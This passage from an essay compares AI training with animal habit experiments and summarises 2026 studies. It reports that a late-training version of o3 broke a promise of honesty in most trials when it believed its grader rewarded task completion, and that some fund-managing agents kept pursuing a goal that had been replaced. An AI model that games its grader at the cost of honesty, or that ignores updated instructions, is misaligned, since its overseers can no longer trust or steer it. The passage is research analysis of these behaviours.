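*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a similar test for studying compulsive behaviour, using an agent that learns from rewards instead of copied answers. Researchers would train one copy briefly and an identical copy at length, make the outcome worthless, and test both without feedback. If the behaviour is a habit, only the copy with long training should continue it, and that copy should still retain information about which action leads to which outcome. Silencing the part of the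 network that links the cue directly to the response should also stop the behaviour, if researchers can find such a part.

Schulz and Scheuber also propose a control that has no counterpart in research on rats. Language models have read a great deal about habits, so a model might persist because it has read that people with habits do. They would therefore give an untrained copy a written account of the training. If that copy also persists, the training may have had no effect beyond what a description can produce. They have not run this experiment.

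Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, came closer to running one. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each on invented documents, some saying that the program grading its work rewarded finishing the task and others that it rewarded honesty. Each copy then faced a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest:

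| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had read that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it had read that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the classic experiments on rats, longer training made behaviour depend less on the value of the outcome. Longer training had the opposite effect on the models studied by Højmark and colleagues, and the later version followed its beliefs about the reward much more closely. This is the opposite of a habit, but it is not reassuring, because the model responded to what the grader would reward even when its developers wanted something else. The result also does not show that the model acquired a new final goal. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model might seek a grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and their measure does not distinguish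 the two. Their models also learned from reward, whereas a distilled model learns by copying.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) changed the purpose by instruction, as the delivery test would. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, models ran a simulated investment fund, first for profit and then, after a change to the standing instruction, to reduce emissions. Two models from 2025, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without written reasoning, consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with written reasoning usually adopted it. In another version, models took over a fund whose goal had changed from low emissions to profit. Most identified the new goal and put new money into profitable companies, but did not sell the old holdings.

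These failures look like habit, and it is suggestive that written reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 change course. However, the old purpose was in the conversation record, not in the weights, so a new conversation would have removed it. The same applies to *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026), which gives an agent many interchangeable tools and secretly changes which of them work. This also changes how the agent can reach the goal, not the goal itself.

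None of these experiments distils a behaviour and then removes the purpose it served. If someone runs the delivery test, a copy trained for a single purpose will most likely keep choosing the bridge more often than the original does, because nothing in its training rewarded attention to the purpose. It is much harder to predict what the copy will do when the bridge is closed.
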